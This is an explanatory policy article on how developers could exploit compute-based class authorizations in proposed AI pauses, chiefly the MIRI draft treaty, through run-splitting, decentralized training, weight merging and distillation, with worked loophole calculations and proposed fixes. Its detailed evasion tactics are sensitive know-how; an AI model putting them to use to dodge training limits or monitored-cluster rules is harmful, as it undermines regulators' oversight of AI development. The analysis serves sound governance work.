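# Run-splitting, threshold structuring and other ways of exploiting pre-authorized classes of AI training

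## What is a pre-authorized class of AI training, and what counts as exploiting one?

Developers train an AI model by having a computer work through large amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model does well at its task. The most capable models, known as frontier models, have mostly been those that took the most computing to train, so many proposals to pause AI development would cap the computing used in training. This is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training the largest models takes more than 10^25 FLOP.

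A pause of this kind would still allow a good deal of training. Hospitals train models to read scans, car makers train driving software, and students train toy language models on a single graphics card. Nobody proposes a pause to stop these projects, and no authority could examine each one. A rule-maker would therefore issue class authorizations, which describe some kinds of training in advance and permit every training run that fits the description. The alternative is an individual licence, where a regulator reviews one named run and permits or refuses it.

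Individual licences and class authorizations differ in who judges a training run, and when. A regulator who issues licences reviews the developer's plans and can ask for changes or refuse. With a class authorization, the regulator decides in advance what kinds of run are allowed, and the developer alone judges whether a particular run fits. This saves everyone a great deal of work, but it means that the description of the class must separate acceptable runs from dangerous ones without a case-by-case review. If it covers any run below a certain size, a developer who could produce something dangerous through many such runs already has permission for every one of them.

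No moratorium on frontier training is in force anywhere. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported in September that bans in the United States and the United Kingdom were still bills. So nobody has seen how developers respond to a class authorization during a pause, and the closest thing to a worked example is a draft.

### The MIRI draft

In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published an example treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would create a coalition led jointly by the United States and China and run by an authority called the Coalition Technical Body. The team offers the treaty's numbers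 as best guesses for negotiators to revise. Article IV sorts training as follows.

| Training | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A run below 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no report and no approval |
| A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval, monitoring |
| A run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| A post-training run above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Activities that the authority deems safe | Carve-outs, some above 10^24 FLOP |

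Each training run in the middle band needs an individual licence. Before the run starts, the authority must receive the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing, and they check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. During the run, the authority can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and can order a halt if the model shows worrying abilities.

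The draft has two kinds of class authorization. The free band at the bottom authorizes runs based on size alone. The carve-outs are based on purpose: they cover safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and whatever else the authority's Director-General deems safe, subject to a veto by either leading state. A carve-out can let a run exceed 10^24 FLOP under oversight, or give runs in the middle band a presumption of approval. This presumption is somewhere between a licence and a class authorization, since an inspector would presumably need a reason to refuse. The draft does not define the listed activities, so the reach of the medical carve-out, for example, would depend heavily on what a developer could plausibly call medical.

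Its definitions matter as much as its numbers. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Examples include fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and large searches over training settings if they update parameters. Pre-training is the run that first fits the parameters to large datasets, before any adaptation to particular tasks. Post-training is any training run after that. All training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect also counts as post-training, whatever the model's size.

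This account of which computing counts as training is broad, but it has no test for where one run ends and the next begins. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues describe the limits as applying to the total operations used to train an AI, which suggests a sum over all stages. But the operative text of Article IV, which a developer's lawyer would rely on, prohibits "any training run exceeding" the threshold, and the definition of post-training treats each later stage as a separate run.

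Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and afterwards it may be too late. They limited computing instead because a regulator can define and count it beforehand. They put the ban at 10^24 FLOP because that is slightly below models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24, and below the level at which they expected danger from the algorithms of the time. The ceiling on post-training is lower because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP, many of them with openly released weights (their parameters, free to download). A treaty could not recall those, but it could try to stop anyone from improving them much. They set the floor at 10^22 because hobbyists would not cross it by accident and models of that size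 had so far looked harmless.

In a separate post on the thresholds, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called it a gamble that 10^24 FLOP would not suffice for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts, and a second gamble that illicit research afterwards would not make 10^22 FLOP suffice. Delay worsens the odds because the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. The institute cites an estimate that it falls about threefold a year, adds that newer data suggest a faster trend, and imagines the agreement taking effect one to two years later. After two years at the threefold rate, a run at the legal maximum of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the older methods, which is well above what DeepSeek-V3 used.

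### How to count the computing in a run

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute, one from the model and one from the machines. The first is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads in training. The six comes from the arithmetic of the usual method. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes a prediction and roughly four more when the algorithm works out the correction. The European Commission, in its published answers about the EU's AI Act, associates 10^23 FLOP with models of one billion parameters and large datasets. The formula shows how large: 10^23 divided by 6 × 10^9 gives about 17 trillion tokens. Under the MIRI draft that run would need inspectors on site. The same model with 1.6 trillion tokens comes to 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP and would need nobody's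 permission.

The second formula is

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

where utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training actually achieves. The MIRI draft takes as its yardstick the H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia with a peak of 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen of them for one week, or 604,800 seconds, give 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP at full utilization, which is where the draft gets its statement that a run of 10^22 takes about a week on that hardware. The choice of sixteen is deliberate: under Article V, any larger cluster must sit in a declared and monitored facility.

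The one-week estimate assumes full utilization. Real training often reaches only about 40 percent, which would stretch the week to 18 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's figure of 730 days for a run of 10^24 FLOP on sixteen H100s also assumes full utilization, and at 40 percent it becomes five years. The error is on the safe side for a regulator, since a small unmonitored cluster trains more slowly than the draft's figures imply.

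Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer might do the same training in 8-bit arithmetic and try to count each operation as half a 16-bit one. The draft rules this out by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

### Laws that already count training compute

Some laws in Europe and the United States use the same kind of threshold, but to trigger duties rather than ban training. Their counting rules are useful here because legislators and officials had to write them with real companies in mind.

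The EU's AI Act presumes that a model ranks with the most advanced once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A provider can argue that its model is harmless despite passing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as one of the most advanced if it proves just as capable. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, people who build on someone else's model take on a provider's obligations only if their modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

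California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and counts fine-tuning towards it, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post. Developers above the threshold must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will place similar duties on large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, from 1 January 2027.

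The same reader warned that regulators might dismiss the MIRI numbers as far outside current practice. The draft's ban starts at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. A company that crosses 10^25 FLOP in Europe has to do paperwork and some testing, whereas the draft would make it illegal to have a model above 10^24 FLOP at all. Companies have little reason to avoid the existing laws, so good behaviour under them is weak evidence of good behaviour under a ban.

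A bill before the US Congress comes closer to a moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would pause work on systems that took 10^25 or more operations to train until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public release, which amounts to an individual licence. Casar told reporters that the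 bill would not pause all AI. In effect, everything below 10^25 operations would be a permitted class, with a limit a thousand times higher than that of the unrestricted class in the MIRI draft.

The bill also has a backstop that applies regardless of size. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading of the text, explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. A developer who kept every run below 10^25 operations and still ended up with such a system would break the law. This would appeal to a rule-maker worried about divided training, because the test applies to the finished model, however many runs produced it. But Reason fairly objects that the sponsors say today's models can automate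 research, so by their own account the ban would already cover systems in use, and the criminal penalties extend to recklessness. An honest developer can calculate whether a run will stay below 10^25 operations, but it is much harder to know in advance whether a model will "greatly accelerate" research.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, promises penalties for anyone who attempts to "violate or circumvent" the pause, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals. "Circumvent" plainly covers more than open violation. But the summary lists no exemptions and gives no method for adding runs together, so it is hard to tell from the summary alone whether two runs of 6 × 10^24 operations on the same model might count as circumvention or as two permitted projects.

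### Planning, structuring and concealment

Suppose the limit is 10^22 FLOP, as in the free band of the MIRI draft, and a laboratory wants to train a model with 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The developer might decide that inspections are too much trouble and shrink the project to 9 × 10^21 FLOP. The result is a smaller model, which was the limit's purpose. This is ordinary planning, and the rules should not punish it.

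Or it might train the model it wanted in four runs, each below 10^22 FLOP, with each later run starting from the previous run's parameters. This is called structuring, a term from banking law for breaking up a cash deposit to stay under the reporting limit. Each run is permitted on its own, and everything the laboratory tells the authorities can be true, yet the laboratory ends up with a model that should have gone to inspectors.

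A third laboratory might do all the training in one run and falsely record 9 × 10^21 FLOP in its logs, or use chips it never declared. This is false declaration or concealment, and it breaks the rule under any interpretation.

The practical way to tell planning from structuring is by what the developer gave up. A planner accepts a weaker model, while a structurer gives up little more than some convenience. This test doesn't settle every case. A team might train a small model, like the result, and decide three months later to continue training it. Its runs would look exactly like a structurer's, even though it never planned to avoid anything. Under a rule based on intent, the team did nothing wrong, but under one based on the model's total compute, it needed permission before it resumed.

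Concealment and structuring also call for different remedies. A regulator needs inspectors, records and informants to detect false logs and hidden chips. But inspectors can do little about structuring until a rule prohibits the split runs when taken together, because until then they would find only permitted runs.

The MIRI draft explicitly prohibits this kind of evasion for chips. States may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to escape the monitoring of large clusters, or rotate small stockpiles among sites to defeat it. Article IV has no such clause for training runs. A few general provisions might fill the gap. Article I obliges states not to permit activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, and Article II presumes that unauthorized development in breach of the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. But both depend on the rest of the text.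 The first covers such activities "as described in this Agreement", and the second applies only once somebody has breached a limit, which someone who structures runs carefully never does. A determined authority could probably still argue that structuring violates the treaty's purpose, but an explicit rule would make that argument unnecessary.

### Unit, measure and limit

Any class authorization based on size has to specify a unit (the thing it applies to), a measure (what it counts about that thing) and a limit. The rules above define these quite differently.

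| Rule | Unit | Measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, free training | Training run | FLOP | 10^22 |
| MIRI draft, unmonitored chips | Cluster | Computing speed | 16 H100s |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | Model | Cumulative FLOP | 10^25 |
| EU guidelines, modified models | Modification | Share of original compute | One third |
| California SB 53 | Model, with fine-tuning | FLOP | 10^26 |
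| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Annual revenue | $500 million |
| Sanders-Casar bill, pause | AI system | Operations in training | 10^25 |

Each tactic for exploiting a class takes advantage of one of these three choices. Run-splitting exploits the choice of unit. If the rule applies to each run, a developer can divide the training into several runs. A chain of fine-tunes has the same effect if the rule counts each one separately. If the unit is a developer or a site, the work can be spread across affiliated companies, partners or buildings.

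Other tactics exploit the measure rather than the unit. When a small model learns from a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, a count of the small model's training FLOP leaves out the computing used to train the larger one. The count also leaves out the computing a finished model uses at run time, when it spends longer on each answer. In the MIRI carve-outs, the measure is the purpose of the work, and the weak point is that the developer chooses the label.

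Developers can exploit the limit without splitting a run, because each improvement in algorithms lets them train a more capable model with the same 10^22 FLOP. The MIRI draft includes research restrictions and a list of approved techniques that are meant to prevent this, but the list applies only to runs above 10^22 FLOP. The research restrictions still formally apply below that threshold, but no inspector reads the code to check compliance.

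## Can one large training run be divided into smaller permitted runs?

A developer can split a training run into pieces and run them one after another, or run them at the same time on separate groups of chips and combine the results. Running them in sequence produces a model almost as capable as a single run would, so a limit on the size of each run restrains developers little by itself. Running them at the same time is harder and wastes some compute, but public projects have already used this method to train models with far more compute than the MIRI draft leaves unrestricted.

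### Stopping and resuming

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the computer runs a batch of data through the model, works out how each parameter should change to reduce the errors, and adjusts all of them slightly. Engineers call the list of proposed changes, one number for every parameter, the gradient. A large run takes many steps. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 steps.

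Each training step depends on earlier steps only through the current state of the training. That state consists of the parameters, the optimizer's records (typically two running averages per parameter, which smooth out the adjustments), the position in the data, and the position in the schedule that sets the size of the adjustments. Developers regularly save this state as a checkpoint so that they don't lose their progress when chips fail. A computer that loads the checkpoint continues with the same arithmetic it would have done without the break, apart from small rounding differences. The break adds the time it takes to save and reload.

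Careless splitting could waste some effort, because adjustments to the model usually shrink towards the end of training and a developer might finish every piece as if it were a complete run. Developers can avoid this because the schedule for those adjustments is flexible. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters that a changing group of participants trained over the internet. Partway through, the project had fewer participants than planned and needed a longer schedule, so the team held the adjustment size constant for 13,500 steps and then let it decay as before.

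*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes sequential splitting as the simplest and most economical way to divide a run, because the technical work hardly differs and "only the logistics change".

### The thousand-year calculation

The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, judging by Epoch AI's estimate that projects that trained models over the internet, using 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, had used a thousandth of the computing behind models like xAI's Grok 4. To stay within a limit of 10^24 FLOP per run, a developer would have to divide a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP into 500 pieces, or into 50,000 if the limit were 10^22. Every piece would be legal if the rule applied to each one separately.

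The time this takes depends on the chips and very little on the number of pieces. The table uses the rates in the appendix to the MIRI draft, where one H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | One piece of 10^22 FLOP | One piece of 10^24 FLOP | The whole 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | 16 years |
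| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 58 days |

In a data centre with 100,000 such chips, a piece of 10^22 FLOP would finish in 100 seconds, and reloading a large model that often would waste a lot of time. But pieces just under 10^24 FLOP would last almost three hours, and the developer would have its frontier model in about two months. Without other measures, a limit on the size of each run would do little more than inconvenience such a developer.

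The same project takes a thousand years on sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, because the limit on hardware caps how fast anyone outside a monitored facility can accumulate training, however they divide it. The limit on runs is for inspectors inside the monitored facilities, who use it to decide what to allow and what to stop.

Scher and colleagues derive the figure of 7.3 days from 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. The figure may look too short to a reader who assumes 16-bit arithmetic, because it would then require the chips to run at full speed, which real training does not reach. A well-run small cluster using 8-bit arithmetic could come close to 7.3 days.

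Training a frontier model through successive runs on one small cluster would take a thousand years, which makes it impractical, but more modest models could be trained this way. Sixteen H100s running continuously deliver about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year. Successive runs of just under 10^22 FLOP would take a single model past 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, to 10^24 in two years, and to 3 × 10^24, the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, in six years. Scher and colleagues accept part of this risk because they think it is probably safe to allow whatever sixteen H100s can train in a realistic time.

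How long a developer could realistically take depends on the length of the pause, and the proposed pause could last for decades. Seferis and Fist, writing about a world without a pause, treat a delay of three years or more as effectively safe because the state of the art will have moved on by then. That reasoning mostly fails under an effective pause, because a developer loses much less by waiting if the frontier isn't advancing.

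### Do the rules add successive runs together?

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to cumulative compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what counts toward the total. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, and it treats everything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, as further development of the same model. Stopping a run, saving the model and resuming training later therefore doesn't create a new model or reset the count.

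The provider must estimate the total before the large run starts. Even if the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep a running total of its actual and expected compute throughout the model's life, which a per-run limit would not require. It must notify the Commission once the total has reached 10^25 FLOP or is going to.

A developer might object that it never did a large pre-training run, only a long row of small ones. Another paragraph of the guidelines closes off this argument. When a developer builds a model from existing weights, for example by using them as the starting point, the computing that produced those weights counts as well. For a chain of runs this gives

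total after run k = computing in run k + total after run k − 1

With pieces of 10^22 FLOP, the total stands at exactly 10^25 after a thousand runs, and the next one crosses the threshold. It makes no difference whether the developer describes the result as one model or as a thousand and one. (Other companies that modify the model come under a separate rule, the one-third test.)

The EU's method has weaknesses that would matter more under a ban. Providers count their own compute, and the Commission accepts any estimate that is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25. That margin is tolerable when the consequence is a late notification, but it is wide for a prohibition. There is also little experience with enforcement, since the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026.

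The MIRI draft has no such sum. Its articles limit each run, and no clause adds one run to the next.

The definition of post-training arguably covers every run on a model after its first, which would lower the ceiling for each later run from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. The definition doesn't limit the number of runs, however. After an opening run of 10^24 FLOP, a developer aiming for 5 × 10^26 would need another 4,990 runs of 10^23.

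Pieces of that size would at least need the inspectors' approval, and the draft does not limit the reasons for refusal. An inspector who received the fortieth request for the same model would presumably ask why. The main gap is in the free band, where Article IV allows runs "without oversight or approval". Developers don't have to report these runs, so the authority would not have the figures to add up.

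A lawyer for the coalition could try to close the gap by arguing that a planned chain of a thousand runs is legally one run. The draft defines a training run as any "computational process" that optimizes an AI's parameters, and the whole chain might well be one such process. The developer's lawyer would reply that the draft defines post-training as a run that comes after another, so it plainly expects one model to have several runs. Both readings are defensible, and the central limit of a treaty should be clearer than that.

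Article VIII's restrictions on research do little to prevent run-splitting. They cover training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", but developers have resumed training from checkpoints for years and can split a run this way without new research.

As written, the limits on training runs would bind only developers who treat their project as a single run, leaving the limit on chips to restrain everyone else. This could be fixed without a new treaty, because Article III lets the Coalition Technical Body propose changes to technical definitions, subject to a veto by either leading state. A definition that included the computation used to produce a run's starting weights would make the articles consistent with the commentary, which refers to the total operations used to train an AI.

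### Training on several clusters at once

Developers already divide every large run among thousands of chips. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different batch of data. The groups then average their gradients and make the same adjustment to every copy. The result is the same as if one machine had processed all the batches together. With ten groups, each does a tenth of the arithmetic. If the groups were at different sites or under different customer accounts, a rule that counted computing by site or account would count ten runs, each a tenth of the size.

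The difficulty is communication, because the groups must exchange a number for every parameter at every step. Inside a data centre, special cables carry this traffic. Epoch AI calculated how long the exchanges would take over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits per second. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, each exchange would take 8 days, and all 235,000 would take about 5,000 years.

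In 2023 Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a way around this called DiLoCo. Each group trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others. The groups then compare how far each copy has moved from the shared starting point, average the movements and begin again from the new common position. If θ is the shared set of parameters, θ_r is the copy held by group r after its separate training, and α is a step size, the update is

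new θ = θ − α × average of (θ − θ_r)

Training copies of a model separately between exchanges is not equivalent to ordinary training, because the copies drift apart. In the DiLoCo experiments, performance suffered only slightly even when the copies took 500 steps between exchanges, which cuts communication 500-fold.

Later methods also shrink what the groups send. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues, so that the chips don't have to wait. SparseLoCo, the method in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), sends only the largest changes. In the version that Lidin and colleagues used, each group picks the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096 and sends each as a 2-bit value with a 12-bit label for its position. This takes 896 bits, 146 times less than the 131,072 needed to send all 4,096 changes at the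 ordinary 32 bits each. The group keeps the unsent changes in a buffer and adds them to later rounds, so most of the information arrives eventually. Because the groups also exchanged changes only once every 30 steps, each uploaded roughly 4,400 times less than in ordinary data-parallel training.

One of the newest methods, *SPICE* (2026), takes this further by having each participant send fewer numbers to more partners, which limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows.

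Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across separate machines. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. The machines making the attempts can use a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date, so they need little contact with the machines that do the training. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a project in which the company Prime Intellect post-trained a 32-billion-parameter model with attempts from more than 800 nodes (each a participating machine or group of machines). The nodes that made the attempts used four times as much computing as the nodes that trained the model. A rule that counted only the operations that update parameters would leave out four fifths of the computing. The Commission's general rule, which counts all computing that contributed to a model's abilities,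 would include it.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a commentary published shortly after OpenAI's o1 models appeared in 2024, warned that these techniques could undermine compute-based limits. It also listed open questions, including whether a run could span data centres with different owners. The training of Covenant-72B has since shown that it can, at least for a model of that size.

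*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two situations that call for different responses from governments: large companies spreading a run over several of their own data centres, and communities pooling smaller machines over the internet. The companies could reach frontier scale much sooner. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Sites of that size are too large to overlook, so a rule-maker mainly has to make sure that all the work on one model is counted together. A rule that does this works equally well for one site or a dozen.

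### How large have internet runs become?

Covenant-72B was the largest pre-training run over the internet when Lidin and colleagues reported it in March 2026. They compared it with two earlier internet projects and with models that companies and researchers had trained in ordinary data centres. The computing figures below are 6 × parameters × tokens. The last column gives the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25 percent.

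| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Trained | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | Over the internet | 32.7 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Over the internet | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Over the internet | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | In a data centre | 65.5 |
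| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | In a data centre | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B did about as well as the data-centre models, slightly better on some tests and slightly worse on others. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense completion, it scored 80.6 against 84.3 for LLaMA-2-70B. Training over the internet may still have reduced its performance, because LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and Covenant-72B's newer training data could hide such a loss. Lidin and colleagues say they could not control for data and training recipes. By contrast, the Consilience checkpoint they tested did no better than guessing on MMLU, even though it had used almost five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1.

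Experiments with a few nodes give more direct evidence of the loss. According to Epoch AI, going from one node to eight under DiLoCo does as much harm as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run on 10,000 nodes (about 8^4.4) would need roughly six times (1.5^4.4) as much compute as a centralized run to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and nobody has tested it at anything near that scale. Waiting for nodes to synchronize also slows training. In INTELLECT-1, the nodes worked for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing, so communication took up about 16 percent of the time.

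This inefficiency slightly helps regulators who count FLOP. A model from a widely scattered run will tend to be weaker than its FLOP count suggests, so regulators who rely on the count will tend to be too cautious rather than too lax.

Covenant-72B still used only about a thousandth of the compute of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run. Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. It doubts they will, because of the hardware needed. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have completed a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much invested in equipment as Bitcoin's, around $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks the techniques could work at frontier scale but does not expect decentralized projects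 to gather enough chips this decade.

For a treaty with limits as low as the MIRI draft's, training runs should be compared with those limits rather than with the frontier. The draft requires inspectors for runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibits runs starting at 10^24 FLOP. Covenant-72B used 48 times the lower limit and nearly half the upper one. Even INTELLECT-1 used six times the lower limit, so both projects would have needed inspectors.

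### Experts trained apart and merged weights

Groups of chips can also train parts of a model without communicating and combine the results at the end. Some language models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks (the experts) and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Seferis and Fist cite 2024 work by Sukhbaatar and colleagues in which the experts train independently and a final round of fine-tuning joins them. When Seferis and Fist wrote, nobody knew whether this would work for frontier models or how efficient it would be.

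An even simpler method is merging, in which a developer averages the corresponding parameters of two or more models of the same design. This generally works only if the models are derived from the same earlier model, because corresponding parameters then have similar functions. The averaging takes almost no compute.

Suppose a developer trains a starting model with 8 × 10^21 FLOP, makes six copies, trains each separately with another 9 × 10^21, and combines them in a final run of 5 × 10^21. Each of these eight runs is below 10^22 FLOP, so a per-run limit of 10^22 would allow them all, even though the finished model took 6.7 × 10^22 in total. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who combines weights must count the computing used to produce all of them, so the total applies.

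The guidelines do not specify how to count the compute used to train the shared starting model. If the developer adds up the full training compute of all six copies, the starting model counts six times and the total rises to 1.07 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting it once gives the compute actually used, but an authority can do this only if it knows that the copies share an origin, which requires a record of each model's lineage.

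The MIRI draft is weaker on this point. It defines a training run as a process that optimizes parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Averaging two model files once involves neither search nor learning, so it is arguably not a training run, and the resulting model would have no run of its own to measure.

It would be hard to fix this by distinguishing merging from distributed training. When α equals 1 in the DiLoCo formula above, the shared parameters cancel out and the update is the average of the copies. Covenant-72B used this setting for most of its training, which, leaving compression aside, was therefore a long series of merges, one every 30 steps. A developer could merge every 30 steps, every 30,000 or only once, and there is no obvious point at which one run becomes several. The European rule avoids the problem because it counts the computing used to produce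 the weights, however often the copies were merged.

### The covered chip cluster

For work done side by side, the MIRI draft relies on its definition of a covered chip cluster. This is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, the size above which monitoring is compulsory. Chips count as one networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- they are in the same place;
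- the connections between their separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second;
- they "are networked to perform workloads together".

The bandwidth figure is about 400 times the home upload speed in Epoch AI's example. Scher and colleagues set it above the speed of ordinary internet connections outside data centres so that private individuals would not break the rule by accident. The third condition has no minimum speed and covers training over the internet however little the participants communicate. INTELLECT-1, for example, used up to 14 nodes with 8 H100s each. Every node was below the limit of 16, but the draft would treat all 112 chips as one covered cluster because they trained one model together. In Covenant-72B, participants were expected to bring at least eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. By Nvidia's published speeds, that is about 18 H100-equivalents, enough for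 a single participant to need registration.

The definition therefore already prohibits unregistered training across small sites. It is harder to apply to small dispersed clusters, though, because each is lawful by itself and they become a covered cluster only by working together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, anticipated this problem and concluded that an agreement might have to monitor even relatively small data centres. They preferred tracking chips to searching for buildings. They also thought it promising to cap the data flowing in and out of a group of chips at a level that allows a model's answers through but is too low for gradients. As training methods come to need less communication, such a cap must be lower to have the same effect.

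MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes to make splitting a run harder by also covering any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. This is the amount in 16 H100s. A site that trains by data parallelism has to hold a complete copy of the model, so a cap on memory limits how large a model each unregistered site can handle. By MIRI's estimate, the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and require five times as many sites, which would make the operation much easier to detect.

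These estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates published experimental results to untested scales, so the exact multiples may be off. The direction seems right, since a lower ceiling per site can only increase the number of sites. However, the repair applies only to chips and leaves Article IV unchanged, so a developer with one small, lawful cluster could still train the same model in consecutive permitted runs.

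## How much can a permitted small model take from a larger one?

Splitting a run leaves the total computing unchanged, so a rule based on the combined total can cover it. In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to reproduce what a larger one, the teacher, does. The computing is harder to count because much of it goes into the teacher. Laboratories distill models routinely because small models are cheaper to run. Meta, for example, distilled the small and mid-sized models of its Llama 4 family from a larger one called Behemoth, according to Epoch AI.

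### What the student learns from

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose a training text reads "the farmer chased the fox", and the teacher, having read the first four words, gives "fox" 70 percent, "dog" 20 percent and "cat" 10 percent. Ordinary training uses only the word in the text and penalizes the student by −log p(fox), where p is the student's own probability. Distillation on output probabilities uses the teacher's whole spread, and the penalty becomes −(0.7 log p(fox) + 0.2 log p(dog) + 0.1 log p(cat)). The general formula is

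loss = −τ² × sum over all tokens a of p_T(a) × log p_S(a)

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The developer calculates both after dividing the models' raw scores by a "temperature" τ, and a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens more weight. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, got the best students with τ = 1, which gives the penalty in the example.

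The student learns more from each token this way, because the teacher's probabilities also show which other words would have been reasonable. But the developer needs those probabilities at every position in the training text, and normally only someone who holds the teacher's weights can get all of them.

Training on written answers asks for much less. The developer sends the teacher questions, collects its replies and trains the student to make those replies likely:

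loss = −log p_S(answer, given the question)

Distillation of this kind needs only text from the larger model. The calculation is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, so an inspector who reads the training code will find nothing unusual and can detect the distillation only by learning where the data came from.

Reasoning traces are the steps that many recent models write out before they answer. A student trains on them with the same loss as on written answers, but it learns the steps as well as the result. Companies often hide the traces or show customers a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes an Anthropic experiment that compared full traces with summaries. A student trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, against 71.8 percent with summarized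 traces. The 8.6-point gap measures only the benefit of full traces over summaries, so the student's total gain from its teacher may well have been larger.

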